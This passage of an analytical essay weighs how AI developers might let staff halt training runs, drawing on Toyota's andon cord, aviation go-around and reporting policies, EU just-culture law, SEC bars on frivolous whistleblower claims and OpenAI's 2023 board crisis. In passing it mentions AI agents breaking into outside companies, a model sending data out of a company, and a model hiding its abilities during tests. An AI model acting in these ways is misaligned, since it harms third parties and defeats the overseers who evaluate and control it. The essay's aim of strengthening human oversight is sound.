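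Frightening people out of half the short halts would save only about $1.2 million. The company would lose more than that if their silence raised the chance of missing a $1 billion disaster by 0.12 percentage points. It would do better to leave the short halts alone and investigate the five long ones more quickly.

As on the railways, a quick check leaves a dishonest person little to gain, so the company rarely needs to judge motives at the first stage. But a clever liar will claim something that takes days to rule out, so the company still needs a way to examine good faith in a few long halts. By then, reviewers will know much more about the claim than they did in the first ten minutes.

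Toyota is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its workers also pull the cord when parts are missing or they need help, so most pulls probably concern something real. Toyota tolerates a huge number of pulls, but that doesn't prove it would tolerate as many false ones.

### Too many alarms and too few people

Alarm fatigue sets in when people hear so many false or trivial alarms that they stop paying attention. A reviewer who has cleared 95 harmless halts may only glance at the next one. If that halt was for a real danger, the reviewer misses it, and everyone now believes that somebody looked into it.

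Grading alerts helps because one red alert among a hundred stands out, but it also means a serious problem can be missed if the grader ranks it too low. Someone might well have graded McClinton's three bowls yellow and allowed a week to deal with them. A company could have a second person regrade a random sample of its lowest-ranked alerts to see how often such mistakes happen.

Overload is a simpler problem. Liker and Meier warn companies not to let workers stop the line until there are enough people to help them, because an unreliable process will otherwise produce more calls than anyone can answer. Suppose a reviewer at an AI developer needs ten minutes for each halt, and eight halts an hour come in from different projects. After four hours, eight halts are waiting, and the last won't be cleared for another 90 minutes. That stop costs $225,000 instead of the $25,000 it would have cost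 without a queue, and managers will start asking who keeps calling halts.

Companies often save money on the people who respond to stops. An employee at a West Virginia plant of the truck maker Hino, which belonged to Toyota's group, wrote in 2019 that team leaders were usually filling in for absent workers and so couldn't help anyone. This is a single anonymous review that Graban found on a job site, but a short-staffed company could easily make the same choice. Graban has also seen a hospital send its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail. PeaceHealth, another American hospital group, requires a nursing supervisor to respond within 10 minutes and other responders to arrive within 90. That is slow compared with Toyota's 30 seconds, but it does require somebody to come.

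People stop reporting problems when nobody responds. Virginia Mason's staff gave this as one reason for not reporting, and *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, an article about hospital incident reports, says that nurses report less when they doubt that reporting will improve safety. In the earlier model, an employee who would lose as much from a mistaken halt as she would gain from a correct one needed to be 50% sure before halting. If managers act on only half of the correct halts, and she gains nothing from the other half, she needs to be 67% sure. Employees will then call fewer halts, and an inattentive manager may think that safety has improved.

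### Which AI work can stop in steps

Training runs suit a tiered halt fairly well. Developers regularly save a copy of the run, called a checkpoint, and can resume from it. A checkpoint can serve as the fixed position on Toyota's line. If the next checkpoint is 20 minutes away, a reviewer can examine the problem while the run continues, and the company loses no computing time if she clears it by then. If she can't, the run stops at the checkpoint with nothing to redo.

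This works only if waiting 20 minutes is safe. If the model seems to be sending data out of the company, someone should stop the run at once, and the company will have to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the repeated computing costs at most about $150,000, and restarting takes additional time.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then to some customers and then to everyone. An employee who sees a problem could hold the release at its current stage while existing users keep their access. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, people can copy them within minutes, and a later halt won't recover those copies.

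Stopping an AI agent that acts on other people's computers prevents its next action but doesn't undo the previous ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, a halt after the first intrusion could have prevented others, but the first company's systems would already have been compromised. For work like this, a stop that causes little disruption has to come before the action, such as making the agent wait for approval before it connects to an unfamiliar system.

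The hardest cases are those a short check can't settle. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities during tests may need weeks to find out. The company could let training continue but cut the model off from outside networks and tools until she has an answer. This would cost far less than stopping the run, though it wouldn't help if training were making the model better at hiding its abilities.

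## Protection for honest error in aviation

Toyota can stop an assembly line to fix a problem, but a crew can't stop an airliner that is approaching a runway. If they have doubts about the landing, they have to abandon it, climb away and try again, a maneuver called a go-around.

Under a no-fault go-around policy, an airline promises not to punish a crew for deciding to go around, even if the landing would have been safe. The trade publication AIN's *No Harm, No Foul, Just Go-around* (2018) counts these policies among the "solid defenses" against landing accidents, but notes that the accidents continue. The promise covers only the decision to go around, so a pilot may still have to explain why she was too high or too fast.

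### How rarely crews go around

An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, is sinking too quickly or doesn't have its wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines choose a height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, by which an approach must be stable. Most policies require the crew to go around if the approach is unstable below that height.

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) studied how well crews follow these policies. They put the share of unstable approaches at 3.5% to 4%, and crews landed anyway in 95% to 97% of those cases. At 4% and 97%, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would abandon only 1,200 of them.

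The report estimates that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach or landing by 83%. But the executive summary describes the 83% as a share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and these made up only 33% of accidents. Taken literally, that would make the preventable share about 27%. Another passage applies a similar figure to all approach and landing accidents, which would support the higher estimate, but even 27% is a large share.

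### Why pilots carried on

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots. About half had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall either their last go-around or their last unstable landing, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to be due to one having more cautious pilots.

| Answer | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
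|---|---|---|
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| Expected company support for a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Agreed with company policy (out of 6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
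| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Thought afterwards that they should have decided differently (out of 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Hardly any of these pilots expected a reprimand for going around, and most expected support. Before the decision, the pilots who went around and those who landed differed most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Pilots who landed safely may remember the approach as less alarming than it felt, which weakens the comparison. Still, many of them thought afterwards that they had made the wrong choice, so they weren't simply defending it.

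Pilots also thought the rules were too strict. In the magazine Premium on Safety (2020), Curtis said that pilots who went around and pilots who landed both found their airline's criteria unrealistic for the conditions that day, and that pilots made their own decisions because they knew managers did little to check. But the two groups agreed with company policy to almost the same extent, so disagreement with it doesn't explain why some went around and others landed.

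Colleagues seem to matter more. Of the pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Pilots who landed were also more likely to feel that the authority structure in the cockpit inhibited them from calling for a go-around. An airline's promise not to discipline a first officer doesn't prevent the captain from thinking less of her.

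Managers knew little about the problem and few wanted to discuss it. A survey received 880 visits, but only 164 managers completed it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers attributed this reluctance to discomfort about the gap between the policy and what crews did.

### The danger of going around

Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The risk of losing control is also higher during a go-around than in other phases of flight. The project reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports and rated 18 as high risk and 25 as moderate. These weren't a random sample, so the ratings don't measure how often go-arounds go wrong.

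If crews abandoned all 40,000 unstable approaches in the earlier example, and one go-around in ten still had a potentially hazardous outcome, the number of such outcomes would rise from 120 to 4,000. Most would not end in an accident, but continuing may well be safer when an approach is only slightly too fast and the runway is long and dry. Blajev and Curtis accepted that a crew should go around only when landing is the riskier choice, and worried that existing guidance encouraged go-arounds from very low-risk approaches. In the earlier formula, the danger of going around is part of *h*, the harm that a halt does beyond its direct cost.

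The low rate of go-arounds therefore doesn't prove that 97% of crews decided badly, but it does show that a safety policy can go almost unused even when pilots are promised immunity. Removing the penalty lets a pilot base her decision on the danger, which doesn't help if she underestimates it. The survey can't show what effect immunity has, because too few of the pilots worked for airlines that punished go-arounds. The rate might have been even lower without immunity.

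A couple of airlines told the researchers privately that their crews followed the policy nearly 100% of the time, so the usual rate isn't inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also wanted pilots to make certain callouts on every approach. If pilots speak only when they see a problem, silence might mean that all is well or that a nervous first officer is keeping quiet. An AI developer could similarly require named engineers to state at each checkpoint whether they see a reason to stop. Engineers with doubts could then raise them when asked, without having to interrupt everyone.

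### Reporting a mistake to NASA

Others can see when a crew aborts a landing, but many aviation mistakes come to light only if somebody admits to them. The FAA began inviting such reports in April 1975. An early form promised no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. The agency soon decided that people would report more if the forms went to someone else, and that August it agreed that NASA would run the system.

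The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude that air traffic control has given her, and the FAA learns of it from the controller. It can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently, not deliberately.
- The violation did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
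- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA makes the last condition easy to meet. It time-stamps the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it and returns the strip to her without keeping a copy. It also removes identifying details from the report itself, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, in which case NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

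A pilot can file as many reports as she likes, but she can't rely on the waiver every time. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, and that finding would presumably count against her if she broke another rule within five years. The waiver binds only the FAA, so her airline could still discipline her if it learned of the violation.

The exclusion of accidents is harder to justify. Two pilots might make the same slip, and only the one whose slip happened to cause an accident would lose her protection. The reason may be that investigators will look into an accident anyway, so the government has less need to offer immunity in return for the pilot's account.

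### Just culture in European law

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 (2014), which began to apply in November 2015, restrains employers as well as governments. It requires aviation staff to report many kinds of safety problem and protects them when they do. The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) quotes the regulation's definition of "just culture". Under that definition, front-line staff are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain unacceptable.

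The definition's reference to experience helps newcomers because it compares a new controller with others who have had the same training. A test of reasonable belief can leave newcomers unprotected.

Under Article 16, an employer may not treat an employee worse because of information in a report, whether she wrote it or a colleague mentioned her in it. Nobody may use the report against her in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments also may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report. They may still apply their criminal law, so she could be prosecuted.

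An employee loses these protections for wilful misconduct. She also loses them for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", but only if she profoundly failed in her professional duty to take care and her conduct caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A mechanic who fits the wrong bolt because two boxes look alike would clearly keep the protections, while a pilot who takes off after seeing thick ice on the wings might lose them.

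Someone still has to decide whether a particular case is protected. Each organisation must write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. A declaration published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) recommends that these rules set out how the organisation will decide whether behaviour was unacceptable and who will take part in the decision. Employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks Article 16.

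### Why being wrong is not enough

Both systems protect people who made a mistake and exclude people who meant to break the rules. The European rule also excludes extreme recklessness. A threat of punishment can influence what people choose to do, but a controller doesn't choose to mishear a number. The threat does give her a reason not to tell anyone about the mistake.

The idea is older than either rule. Slides by Prospect, a British trade union, reproduce a notice from the production of Hurricane fighter planes in 1940. The notice promised leniency to workmen who revealed a fault and warned of serious consequences for those who hid one.

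Recklessness is different because the person could usually have noticed the danger and acted differently. The European rule requires the risk to be obvious, which also lowers *e* in the earlier model because a reviewer is less likely to mistake bad luck for recklessness.

### The cost of protecting careless people

Immunity for inadvertent errors can protect a pilot who keeps making mistakes because she never reads her checklist properly, as well as a careful colleague who makes only one. The FAA's conditions limit this by excluding incompetence and requiring a clean record. European law does not require a clean record, but it lets authorities take any action needed for safety, which presumably includes making the pilot retrain. Someone who is careless, but not grossly so, will still escape punishment in many cases.

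Defenders of immunity reply that losing the reports would cost more than punishing careless staff would save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline receives 1,000 reports a year with immunity and would receive 400 without it. If one report in 1,000 leads to a repair that prevents a $100 million accident, losing 600 reports would cost $60 million a year on average. Punishing careless staff would have to prevent more harm than that to be worthwhile. The argument depends on how many reports immunity brings in.

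Fear suppressed reports in Europe. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) cites a 2012 assessment that found people were afraid of repercussions for reporting. The central European database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a rise of about 45%. The Commission compared this with an estimate of what would have happened without the regulation, and found that growth in air traffic did not explain the whole increase.

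Immunity can't explain all of the increase in reporting, because the regulation also widened the duty to report and made some organisations set up reporting systems for the first time. The protections were also far from complete. The European Commission found that 11 countries had failed to designate the national body meant to uphold them. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew that their country had one. People are unlikely to have reported more because of a body they had never heard of, though they may have trusted their employer's rules.

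The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission thought the regulation had probably contributed, but acknowledged that it could not separate this effect from those of other safety measures.

Removing names from a report doesn't always hide who made it. In a small organisation, colleagues can often work it out from the circumstances, and the same would be true at an AI developer with five people on a night shift.

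### Stopping other people's work

NASA's system protects people who report their own mistakes. They usually gain nothing from a report except that protection, and reading it delays nobody. An engineer who halts a training run holds up other people's work and might benefit from the delay. Some reports can also stop work, as with Southwest's mechanics, whose fault reports could ground an aircraft. But evidence that immunity produces more reports doesn't show that it would produce more good halts, or how many bad ones would come with them.

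The FAA's terms would also need rewriting, because they protect inadvertent acts and halting a training run is deliberate. Protection for a halt has to depend on whether the person acted in bad faith. A version of the European exception could remove protection from someone who stops a cooling system without checking the alarm that shows people's lives depend on it.

AI developers could adopt only part of aviation's confidentiality. Reviewers have to question the person who called a halt, so they need to know who she is. They could keep her name from the managers who decide her pay, although this would be harder than in aviation because a halt is much more visible than a mailed report. Once someone has dealt with the immediate danger, an outside body could collect accounts of halts and near misses, as NASA does for aviation incidents.

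The FAA's separation of findings from penalties would work well for safety halts. A reviewer could record that the hazard wasn't real, so that colleagues learn from the mistake, without penalizing the engineer who called the halt. The filing deadline would also help, because if she writes down what she saw within a few days, a later reviewer can judge her on the evidence she had rather than on what was learned afterwards.

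Some people will need protection both for halting a run and for the error that made the halt necessary. Suppose an engineer realises that she gave a model access to the internet by mistake. To stop the run, she has to reveal her error. If the company protects her for halting the run but punishes her for the error, she has a reason to correct the setting quietly and let the run continue, and nobody will check what the model did while it was connected.

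AI developers should not adopt the clean-record condition unchanged. An engineer who halted work at the earlier threshold of 1 in 278 would almost always be mistaken, even if she judged the odds perfectly. If one mistaken halt ended her protection for five years, she would probably lose it the first time she used it. A company could instead count only findings that she had lied about a hazard.

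## Repeated frivolous claims to the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can permanently bar people from its reward programme for whistleblowers if they lie or if it finds that at least three of their applications were baseless. The SEC's rule is more lenient towards a first offence than the FAA's, under which a pilot can lose the waiver for five years over a single earlier violation.

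The programme pays people whose information leads to a successful SEC case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. After each such case, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip helped can apply for an award. Applying for every award takes little effort and might bring in millions of dollars.

### Hundreds of applications

By March 2014, one claimant had filed 196 applications for whistleblower awards, covering almost every notice the SEC had posted. The SEC's *Preliminary Determination of the Claims Review Staff* (2014) found that all but one lacked "even a superficial factual nexus" to the relevant case. In one case, the claimant unsuccessfully challenged the denial of an award, which delayed payments to three legitimate whistleblowers. The claimant kept applying even after officials explained the rules by phone and in writing.

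A second claimant filed 14 applications on one day in December 2013 and 11 on another in August 2014. According to the SEC's *Preliminary Determination of the Claims Review Staff* (2015), this person also refused to withdraw any of them after officials explained the problem.

The SEC had no specific rule against frivolous applications at the time, so it barred both claimants for knowingly making false statements. Officials inferred that the claimants were lying partly because what they wrote was "utterly incredible" and partly because they refused to back down. The second inference is weak, because people often keep believing in a hopeless claim after someone has explained why it is hopeless.

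When the SEC proposed a new rule in 2018, it said that a few people had each filed dozens of baseless award applications, some more than a hundred. These applicants could also delay other people's awards by objecting at every opportunity.

### The three-application rule

Rule 21F-8(e), which took effect in December 2020, lets the SEC permanently bar anyone who makes three or more award applications that it finds frivolous or "lacking a colorable connection" between the tip and the case. The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) describes a frivolous claim as one without "any reasonable or plausible connection" to the case. The SEC can still bar someone after a single finding that they knowingly made a materially false statement.

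An application can fail without being frivolous. For example, an accountant might report false sales figures at her company when investigators already have the same evidence from someone else. She may get no award, but her tip is clearly related to the case. The SEC also doesn't have to decide whether a frivolous applicant is lying, so it avoids the weak inference it relied on earlier.

Under the current text, in eCFR's *Eligibility and forms*, the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower first tells the claimant that an application looks frivolous. If the claimant withdraws it within 30 days, it doesn't count towards a bar. The office must offer this chance only for the first three such applications, so someone who withdraws all three could file three more before facing a bar. If staff recommend a bar, the claimant can respond in writing before the commissioners decide.

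Nearly all commenters supported the proposal, but they disagreed about how many frivolous applications should lead to a permanent bar. Some wanted one or two, while another wanted three within a year. The SEC kept three, with no time limit. A bar also covers the person's other pending applications, which the SEC rejects without considering their merits.

### How the SEC has used it

The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2021) barred a claimant who had filed hundreds of award applications since 2017. The three claims it decided were based on tips about the foreclosure of the claimant's own home. After a warning in January 2021, the claimant withdrew all the applications, then changed their mind a few days later. The SEC issued the bar in September and had announced a second one by the end of that month (SEC, 2021).

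*Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that the SEC barred one more person in fiscal 2024. The SEC barred another five in fiscal 2025, bringing the total under the rule to at least eight. It amended the rule again in 2022, but the three-application trigger and the 30-day window were still in place in August 2026.

The SEC bars few people, even among those whose claims fail. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records final denials to 275 people that year. The rise from one bar to five could mean that more people abused the programme or that the SEC enforced the rule more strictly.

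The rule does little about people who flood the SEC with tips, because its three-strike count covers only award applications. Two people have sent a large share of all tips since 2023. The figures for the first two years come from Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), another law firm:

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
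| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The number of tips from other people did not collapse while the SEC was barring people for frivolous claims. This is only weak evidence that the bars did not deter legitimate tips, because many other things affect how many people report fraud, and a rise in bad tips could hide a fall in good ones.

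### Rewards, penalties and unreliable courts

In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, economists Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo studied how to deter false reports. In their model, an employee may report a real fraud or invent one, and she weighs a possible reward against the risk of retaliation. A court then judges her report and, if it rejects it, may punish her for lying. The court can make mistakes both in judging the report and in deciding whether she lied.

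"Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud" finds that when retaliation is severe, honest people need larger rewards to come forward. Larger rewards also attract liars, so the penalties for false reports have to rise too. This works only if courts are accurate enough, because inaccurate ones will punish honest people and reward liars.

As a simplified example, suppose the reward is $2 million and retaliation would cost an honest employee $1 million. A liar who is about to leave the company has no retaliation to fear.

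| | Accurate court | Inaccurate court |
|---|---|---|
| True reports upheld | 80% | 60% |
| False reports upheld | 10% | 40% |
| Rejected true reports punished as lies | 5% | 20% |
| Rejected false reports punished as lies | 50% | 30% |
| Smallest penalty that deters the liar | $0.44 million | $4.4 million |
| Honest employee's expected gain at that penalty | $0.6 million | −$0.16 million |

With the accurate court, a moderate penalty deters the liar and hardly affects the honest employee. With the inaccurate court, the penalty has to be ten times as large, so the honest employee does better by keeping quiet. The company could persuade her to report by raising the reward to $2.5 million, but deterring the liar would then require a penalty of almost $5.6 million. If the court couldn't tell true reports from false ones at all, no combination of reward and penalty would attract the honest employee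 without also attracting the liar.

For safety halts, this is a reason to avoid heavy penalties when reviewers can't reliably judge honesty. It is also another reason to protect people from retaliation, because if honest employees have less to fear, the company doesn't need large rewards, and without large rewards it has less need for severe penalties.

The model fits halts imperfectly because a fraudulent whistleblower is paid only if the court believes him, while someone who calls a halt in bad faith gets what he wants from the stoppage itself, even if reviewers later reject his claim. If reviewers catch one in ten of these people, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to deter them.

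### Reports that nobody can check

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied the harder problem of how an organisation should respond to reports it can't verify. In their model, an employee sees whether a manager is misbehaving and can secretly tell the organisation, which decides whether to intervene. The manager can't see her message, but he can see an intervention and can threaten to retaliate against her if one happens.

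If the organisation intervenes only after a report, the manager will know from any intervention that she reported him. His threat may then keep her quiet, and if it does, he never has to carry it out.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that the organisation should make its interventions reveal less about whether an employee has reported her manager. It should sometimes intervene without a report, and may also have to ignore some reports. A manager who has threatened to punish her if the organisation intervenes would then have to do so even after interventions she did not prompt, at some loss to himself, or give up the threat. They also showed that the number of reports is a poor measure of misconduct, just as the number of cord pulls is a poor measure of the problems on an assembly line.

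An AI developer could let staff request halts confidentially and also stop runs at random for brief inspections, so that a manager who saw a run stop wouldn't know whether anyone had requested it. This wouldn't help an engineer who has to press the stop button in front of her colleagues. It would be better to add random stops and act on every request than to ignore some requests, since an ignored request might concern a billion-dollar disaster.

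In the model, the organisation can't punish false reports because it never learns which ones are false. Some halts at an AI developer would present the same problem. If an engineer says that an AI model is hiding its abilities and months of tests find nothing, the reviewers still can't be sure that she was wrong, let alone that she lied.

### Baseless halts and mistaken ones

A company that wants its own version of the SEC's rule should count only baseless halts, where the evidence the person cites has no plausible connection to the hazard they claim. Ordinary mistaken halts would not count, because the evidence for them does have such a connection.

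If engineers lost the right to halt after three mistaken halts, a careful engineer who halted at the earlier threshold of a 1 in 278 chance of danger would have about a 99% chance of losing that right without having caught a real danger. The rule would take the right away from people who were using it properly.

A researcher might halt a run whenever a deception score rises by one point. His first halt would be a mistake. Once reviewers have shown him that changes of that size are noise, another halt on the same grounds is baseless, even if he is sincere. If he later halts a run because of evidence from a new test or a much larger jump in the score, that halt shouldn't count against him.

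Reviewers also have to be sure they examined the earlier claim properly. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC several times from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The SEC failed to uncover the fraud before it collapsed in 2008. A rule that treated every rejected warning as baseless would have counted against Markopolos, who was right. Reviewers should write down what they tested and why the results answer the concern, so that someone else can check.

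Old findings should expire as well. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 2% of a careful engineer's halts baseless. If she makes 50 halts over her career, she has about an 8% chance of receiving three such findings. If only the past year counts and she makes ten halts a year, the chance in any one year is below 0.1%. The SEC rejected a one-year limit, but it has much less reason to worry about losing a good applicant than an AI developer has to worry about losing a careful engineer.

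### Milder steps than losing the right

An AI developer needs to respond to repeated baseless halts faster than the SEC responds to frivolous award applications, because a halt stops work immediately, while an application can wait. In the foreclosure case, the SEC took nearly eight months to bar the claimant after warning them. If an engineer called a baseless ten-minute halt every working day for that long, and each halt cost $25,000, the developer would lose about $4 million.

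However, the company also has more to lose than the SEC by excluding someone. The SEC's rule stops a barred person from claiming awards, but nothing in its text stops them from sending tips. An engineer who loses her halt right can still email a concern, but she can't stop the run. Taking away the right would save the company $4 million over those eight months. If there were more than a 0.4% chance that she would be the only person to stop a $1 billion disaster in that time, the company's expected loss would exceed the savings.

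The first response to a false claim can be a warning. In one case, the SEC's staff told a claimant that they would consider recommending a bar if the false statements continued. A company could likewise warn an engineer first, and let them withdraw a halt without penalty once someone has explained the mistake. Withdrawing the halt would restart the work. The SEC's limit on penalty-free withdrawals is worth copying, because otherwise someone could stop a run for an hour, withdraw the halt and do it again the next day.

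If the baseless halts continue, the company could delay the effect of that person's halts. Their next halt would start an immediate review, but the run would continue until the reviewer answered or the next checkpoint arrived. This suits someone who keeps raising the same harmless anomaly, but an urgent claim, such as one that a model is sending data out of the company, should still stop the run immediately.

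The company could instead require a co-signer, a second person who agrees that the concern is worth a stop. If co-signers refused all the baseless halts but supported four out of five valid ones, the company would save the same $4 million and lose only a fifth of the protection. The requirement would then be worthwhile unless the chance that the engineer alone would stop a disaster exceeded 2%. She should be able to ask anyone with relevant knowledge, including people outside her team, since her colleagues may be afraid of the same manager. A co-signer must also be available at night.

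Neither restriction would reliably stop a faction, because its members could sign each other's halts. The company would need evidence of dishonesty to act against a faction, and in that case taking away the right entirely makes more sense. Australian courts and tribunals can disqualify a safety representative who acts for an improper purpose, and Canadian officials can refuse to investigate a frivolous refusal, but the manager whose work has stopped does not make that decision in either country.

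One claimant told the SEC that barring him appeared to be an attempt to avoid paying his claims. A barred engineer could make a similar accusation more credibly if the decision came from a manager whose bonus depended on finishing the run. Someone outside the project should therefore decide any restriction, and the engineer should have a chance to respond beforehand.

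## Factions, leaks and a review afterwards: OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job four days later. The following spring, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had complained to the board about the company's security. Neither episode was a halt of training, but an engineer who stops a training run could face the same problems. The board's power to remove the chief executive was a safeguard, yet its use looked to many people like one faction attacking another. Aschenbrenner's complaint became entangled with an alleged leak.

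### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still governed all its activities. Four directors voted Altman out: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement, without examples, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job.

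Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI according to Fortune (2024), announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, whom the directors had also removed from the board. The directors gave in, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

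The letter may be weaker evidence against the directors than it looks. Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he later testified he did it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Other employees may have signed for the same reason, whatever they thought of the accusation.

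### What the witnesses said

Sutskever was testifying in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he had prepared a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

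Toner gave a similar explanation in December 2023, when she told the Wall Street Journal that Altman's removal was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She added in 2024 that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and that after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe" what he told them (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to the safety work of Anthropic, a rival developer, than to OpenAI's.

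If that is true, it is further evidence for the directors' charge. It also gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone. Sutskever also disclosed that, after the removal, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. This looks worse for the directors, and someone who already suspected a plot would find it very suspicious, but the directors might simply have been trying to rescue a company whose staff were in revolt.

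Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the directors made interim chief executive, agreed with much of the criticism of Altman but wanted him to stay. She testified that he said opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully because she feared the company would fall apart.

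Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer asked him about the former directors' accusations, he mostly said he was not aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

Most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company, but Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company.

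The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board in 2023. The verdict is therefore not a finding that Altman was honest, even though the judge had said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed (quoted in Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*).

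### One sentence and many motives

The directors' one-sentence explanation was consistent with several accounts. Altman might have deceived them, or they might have wanted to slow the company down and used his alleged lack of candour as an excuse. Toner might have been retaliating against him. As with the attribution problem at Southwest, people could see what had happened but couldn't tell why.

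The directors had far more evidence than they published. They may have had good reasons to hold it back, since some of it came from executives who still worked for Altman, and a detailed accusation could have led to a lawsuit. But they could have said more than one sentence without releasing all 52 pages. On the first day, they could have shown senior staff two or three dated examples with the witnesses' names removed. Even Murati, who already shared many of their complaints, thought they had not justified the decision, so their silence probably lost them allies.

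An engineer who halts a run should therefore say at once why it worries her and what result would convince her it is safe to continue. If she says only that she has lost confidence in the run, her colleagues will guess at her reasons from what they know of her friends and enemies.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned, the new board appointed two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review of the events. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to an update from OpenAI (2023). This was an after-the-fact review of a dismissal, not of a halt.

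WilmerHale began on 8 December 2023 and finished the following March. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at the removal, at management and governance problems that people had already raised with the old board, and at other problems they came across themselves. OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

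| Question | Published finding |
|---|---|
| Did the directors announce their real reasons? | Yes |
| Did they act because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development? | No, they acted because they had lost trust in Altman |
| Were they entitled to remove him? | Yes, they had broad discretion |
| Did they investigate properly first? | No, they acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond |
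| Did they expect to destabilise the company? | No, they thought they were easing management problems |
| Did Altman's conduct require his removal? | No |
| Had Altman misled the board? | No finding either way |

The review considered the directors' motives separately from whether they had made the right decision, as any review of a halt should. The new board had reversed the old board's decision, but its chair, Taylor, told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODAloop (2024).

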